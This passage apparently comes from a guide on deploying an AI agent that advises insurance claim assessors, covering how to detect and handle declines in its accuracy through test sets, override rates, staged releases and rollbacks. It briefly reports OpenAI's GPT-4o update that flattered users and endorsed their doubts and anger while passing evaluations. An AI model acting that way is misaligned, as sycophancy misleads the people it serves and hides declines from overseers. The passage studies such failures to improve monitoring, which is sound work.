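Letting the agent decide every claim makes sense only if it is well above the upper limit of 90%. At 95%, it would beat the pair by 2.5 points. If it then fell to 85%, it would do 2.5 points worse than the pair, because nobody would be there to correct its mistakes. As with the lower limit, the company should therefore require a margin larger than the measurement error plus the expected decline. It also needs to consider who is legally responsible for the decisions and whether claimants can get mistakes corrected.

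Having more copies of the agent check its work would provide less protection than expected, because the copies often make the same mistakes. Beaumaster and Schrater tested this with language models that had to infer which of two hint conventions each player was using in the card game Hanabi. Claude Opus 5.5 was wrong about 11% of the players for whom it had evidence. Three copies were all wrong about the same player 9% of the time, compared with the 0.15% expected if their mistakes were independent. Three different models did somewhat better, but they still shared many of their mistakes.

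## Detecting and handling a decline after deployment

An agent that was good enough when the insurance company deployed it can get worse later. The supplier may release a new version of the model, or the computers that run it may develop faults. The agent can also get worse because the company's use of it changes. A flood may bring in hundreds of claims of a kind it has rarely handled, or assessors may start typing vaguer questions. The supplier's tests won't show this second kind of decline, so the company has to do its own checks.

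### Faults in running Claude in 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that worsened some of its Claude models' answers in August and September 2025. The first began on 5 August, when 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer texts. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests made the fault more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message go to the wrong server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some people got a run of bad answers while others noticed nothing.

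The other two faults began in late August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, or obvious errors into code. The other could exclude the most probable next word from a model's options.

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation only late in the month. It deployed a fix for the first fault on 4 September, 30 days after the fault began. On 9 September, the blogger Willison (2025) quoted a status notice that gave users the dates of the affected periods. Three days later, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) added Opus 3 to the list of affected models.

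Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company reports how many requests the first fault affected, but not how much accuracy fell. If every misdirected request had been answered wrongly, an agent that was otherwise right 90% of the time would have lost 0.7 percentage points of accuracy at first and 14 in the worst hour, though the real losses were probably smaller.

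### Changes to Claude Code in 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traces users' complaints about a decline in spring 2026 to three changes to the product around the model.

| Change | Began | Reversed or fixed | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default, for faster answers | 4 March | 7 April | 34 days |
| A bug that kept deleting the agent's earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | 15 days |
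| An instruction to write shorter answers | 16 April | 20 April | 4 days |

Users said that Claude Code seemed forgetful, repetitive and less intelligent. Anthropic gives a figure for only one loss, a 3% drop on one evaluation, which it traced to the instruction to write shorter answers. Several weeks of testing before the release had shown no decline, and engineers found the drop only when they ran a broader set of evaluations afterwards.

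### Complaints without a decline, and declines without complaints

In both cases users noticed a problem before the developer had measured one. But complaints can also increase when an agent hasn't changed. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. Voters can choose the better answer, call a tie, or say that both are bad. The votes were cast from May 2023 to August 2024 on models whose versions were fixed.

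For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In 2024, the stronger model's share of votes that picked a winner stayed flat. Voters apparently became harder to please as better models appeared, since the same people also voted more harshly over time.

The insurance company can check whether assessors have become harsher by saving some of the agent's old answers and mixing them, unlabelled, with new ones for assessors to rate. If the old answers' ratings fall too, the assessors' standards have probably risen. Chen and colleagues similarly used votes on other models that hadn't changed to estimate how much harsher people had become. Correcting for this reduced the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

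Complaints can also have several small causes. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that OpenAI investigated complaints about its coding agent, Codex, and found no single large fault. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and a bug affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. People were also running longer sessions, so Codex more often had to replace the conversation with a summary, and its performance fell as the number of summaries grew.

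A lack of complaints doesn't prove that the agent is unchanged. In *What Lies Beneath?* (Mohanty, Lim and Luther, 2025), 252 people searched for matches to American Civil War portraits, and each search used one of two face-recognition models, chosen at random. The models scored 0.79 and 0.41 for how well they ranked correct matches. After each search, participants judged whether the model had changed since the previous search, and they were right 49% of the time. They reported a change in 57% of cases where the model had changed and in 62% of cases where it hadn't.

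Even so, they gave the better model a higher average rating, 34 versus 18 on a scale from −100 to 100. Pooling ratings from many assessors may therefore reveal a change that individual assessors can't identify.

### Why a five-point fall takes weeks to detect

Suppose the company handles 200 claims a day and has experts score the agent's advice on 20 of them. They should find an average of two mistakes a day if the agent is right 90% of the time, and three if it is right 85% of the time. But even if the agent stayed at 90%, they would find three or more mistakes on about one day in three.

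To have an 80% chance of detecting the fall at the usual 5% significance level, the experts need about 680 scored claims from before it and 680 from after it. At 20 claims a day, each period takes 34 working days. If the company already knows precisely that the agent used to be right 90% of the time, about 315 new claims are enough, which takes 16 working days. Testing only for a decline reduces that number to about 250.

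In the meantime, the team makes five more wrong decisions a day if assessors use advice as before and their sensitivity is 0.5. That adds up to about 80 over 16 days and 170 over 34. Testing the results repeatedly as they come in doesn't solve the problem, because ten such tests raise the chance of a false alarm from 5% to about 19%.

Random scoring is almost useless for finding a rare fault. Anthropic's first fault could have caused a fall of at most 0.7 points at the start. Detecting a fall that small would require about 28,000 scored claims in each period, which would take more than five years at 20 a day. It is better to look for visible symptoms of a fault, as Anthropic now does by testing for unexpected characters before it releases a change.

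### What to monitor

The table compares the measures the company could use to detect a five-point fall in the agent's accuracy. The times for scored claims assume that 20 are scored a day. The shorter time in each range is for a comparison with a known baseline.

| Measure | How soon it can reveal the fall | When it can stay flat |
|---|---|---|
| Agent accuracy on a fixed test set | Within a day of an update | Claims or questions change, or a fault affects few requests |
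| Agent accuracy on recent claims | 16 to 34 working days | New mistakes and improvements cancel out |
| Joint accuracy on recent claims | 60 to 125 working days | Assessors work harder to make up for the agent |
| Acceptance and override rates | Within days, if assessors reject more advice | Assessors follow the new mistakes |
| Repair time | Within days, if assessors find the mistakes | Nobody notices the mistakes |

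The fixed test set gives the earliest warning of a worse model because the company can run the same claims every night and already knows the answers. If an update changes whether the agent is right on 7% to 11% of claims and lowers its accuracy by five percentage points overall, about 220 to 340 test claims are enough to detect the decline. The company needs to add new claims occasionally, or the set will stop resembling its work.

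Joint accuracy matters most to the company, but it gives a late warning when assessors make up for part of the agent's decline. In the running example, it falls by only 2.5 points. If assessors stop relying on the agent, joint accuracy falls faster, but the override rate will probably show this first.

Acceptance rates are easy to track because nobody has to know the right answer, but they can stay the same while the team's accuracy falls. In the running example, if each claim has two possible decisions, the assessor accepts 91% of the advice from an agent that is right 90% of the time. Suppose the agent's accuracy falls to 85%, and she accepts the newly wrong advice as often as she used to accept correct advice on the same claims. Her acceptance rate stays at 91%, but joint accuracy falls from 90% to 85.5%.

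A rise in overrides is also ambiguous until experts check whether the rejected advice was right in a sample of the overridden claims. Repair time is easier to interpret. In the earlier repair example, a fall from 90% to 85% raises the average repair time per task from 3 minutes to 4.5, even if the finished work is as good as before.

Approval ratings can even favour a worse agent. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that led GPT-4o to flatter people and endorse their doubts and anger. The update generally did well in the company's standard evaluations, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update.

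Some measures hide a decline because they leave out what the agent missed. In Mohanty and colleagues' experiment, people found 63% of the correct matches that the better model had retrieved and 56% of those that the weaker one had retrieved. Neither figure counts the correct matches that the model failed to retrieve. If the insurance company's agent selects claims for a fraud check, the company should also check some claims that the agent didn't select.

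### Releasing a new version in stages

The company can limit the harm from a bad update by giving it to a tenth of its assessors first. If the new version is five points less accurate, those assessors will make about one extra wrong decision every two days, compared with five a day if the whole staff used it. But the company won't detect the decline any sooner with a small pilot. If the experts divide their 20 scored claims a day between the pilot group and everyone else, they need 68 working days to collect 680 from each. After 20 days, they could expect to detect only a fall of about ten points or more.

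A pilot also fails if the company measures the wrong thing. Anthropic normally releases changes to small groups first, and OpenAI tried its GPT-4o update on a small number of users, but neither company stopped the problem at that stage.

Comparing the two versions on the same claims is much faster. The company can run both on all 200 claims each day while showing assessors only one version's advice. When each claim has only two possible decisions, the experts need to judge only the claims on which the versions disagree. If the same 7% to 11% of answers change, two days of claims would usually be enough to detect a five-point fall, and the experts would have to judge only about 15 to 40 of them.

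This comparison also gives the company a list of claims that the agent used to get right and now gets wrong. The company should first look on this list for the kinds of claims that assessors have stopped checking.

### Telling people about the change

Announcing a new version without explaining what changed may not help people use it. Mohanty and colleagues asked ten regular users of a photo-identification website to compare its old model with a new one. The users knew which was new, but not how it differed. They preferred the new model for 54 photos and the old one for 27, and chose both for 19. They formed conflicting theories about the models. Some thought the old one was slower, although both took the same time.

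People may also ignore a notice. When Anthropic reduced how much Claude Code reasons by default, it explained the change in the product and later added reminders that users could switch back, but most kept the new default. Some may have preferred faster answers, but Anthropic reversed the change after more complaints.

Examples seem to work better when they show where the old and new versions of an agent differ most. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) had 280 people correct an agent's moves in a simple computer game. The agent then changed, sometimes for the worse, and most participants compared the old and new versions before choosing one. Some watched both versions play the board they had just seen, while others watched them play a board on which their scores differed most. When the new version was worse across 18 boards, participants who watched the familiar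 board chose correctly 42.0% of the time, compared with 72.7% for those who watched the board with the largest difference.

People who saw the largest differences were the most willing to let the agent play for them in a final round for money, although their lead over two of the other three groups was not statistically significant. The participants were not professionals and the task was a game, so the effect on insurance assessors could be smaller. But the company could easily show them a few claims that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong.

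A warning can still do more harm than good if it drives people away from a useful agent, as some experiments on algorithm aversion suggest. At 85% accuracy, the agent in the running example still adds 7.5 points to an assessor's accuracy. If a warning made 10% of assessors stop using it, the others would have to raise their accuracy on claims where the agent is wrong from 45% to 51% to keep average accuracy the same. If 30% stopped, the others would have to reach 66%.

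The company should therefore name in its warning the kinds of claims on which the agent has got worse and, if the tests support this, tell assessors that its advice on other claims is as good as before. The company can then compare how often assessors override the agent on the two groups of claims. If assessors also start rejecting more advice on the unaffected claims, the warning was probably too broad.

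### Going back, or working without the agent

Returning to the old version is the simplest remedy when an update caused the decline. OpenAI finished releasing its GPT-4o update on a Friday and decided by Sunday that the model was behaving badly. It changed the model's instructions that night to reduce the harm, then began a full rollback on Monday that took about 24 hours. A company that buys its agent can roll back only if the supplier still offers the old version, so its contract should require the supplier to keep that version available for some time after each update.

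The company should decide in advance when it will roll back, for example when the agent's accuracy is no longer safely above break-even. Rolling back is often easy enough that weak evidence justifies it. Anthropic reversed one change for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, even though it couldn't reproduce the fault on that model. If the company accepts a false alarm in one check out of five, it needs only about 120 scored claims, or six days' work, for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point fall from a known baseline.

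Going back to an old version won't help if the claims have changed. After a flood, the company may have to withhold the agent's advice on flood claims while continuing to use it for other claims. If a fault affects every version, assessors have to work without the agent.

Assessors can judge claims well without the agent only if they have kept in practice. Every few months, the company could have 20 assessors each judge 20 old claims without it. These 400 decisions would also show their unaided accuracy to within four percentage points at best. Managers should also decide beforehand which claims can wait, because if a claim takes 8 minutes with the agent and 20 without it, the same staff can handle only 40% as many.
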